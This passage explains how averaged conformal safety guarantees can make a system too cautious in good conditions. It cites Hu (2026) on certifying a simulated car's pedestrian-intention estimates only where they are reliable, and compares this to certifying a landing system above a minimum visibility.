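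A guarantee averaged over all conditions can also make a system too cautious in good conditions, because it has to allow for a few bad ones. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studies a simulated car that estimates a pedestrian's intentions. If those estimates fail only in certain situations, a standard conformal guarantee can reach its target only by restricting the car everywhere. Hu instead certifies the car only in situations where the estimates should be reliable, which permits a much larger set of states. For fog, the equivalent would be to certify a landing system only above some minimum visibility. Engineers would still have to identify the condition, and the aircraft would have to measure it.
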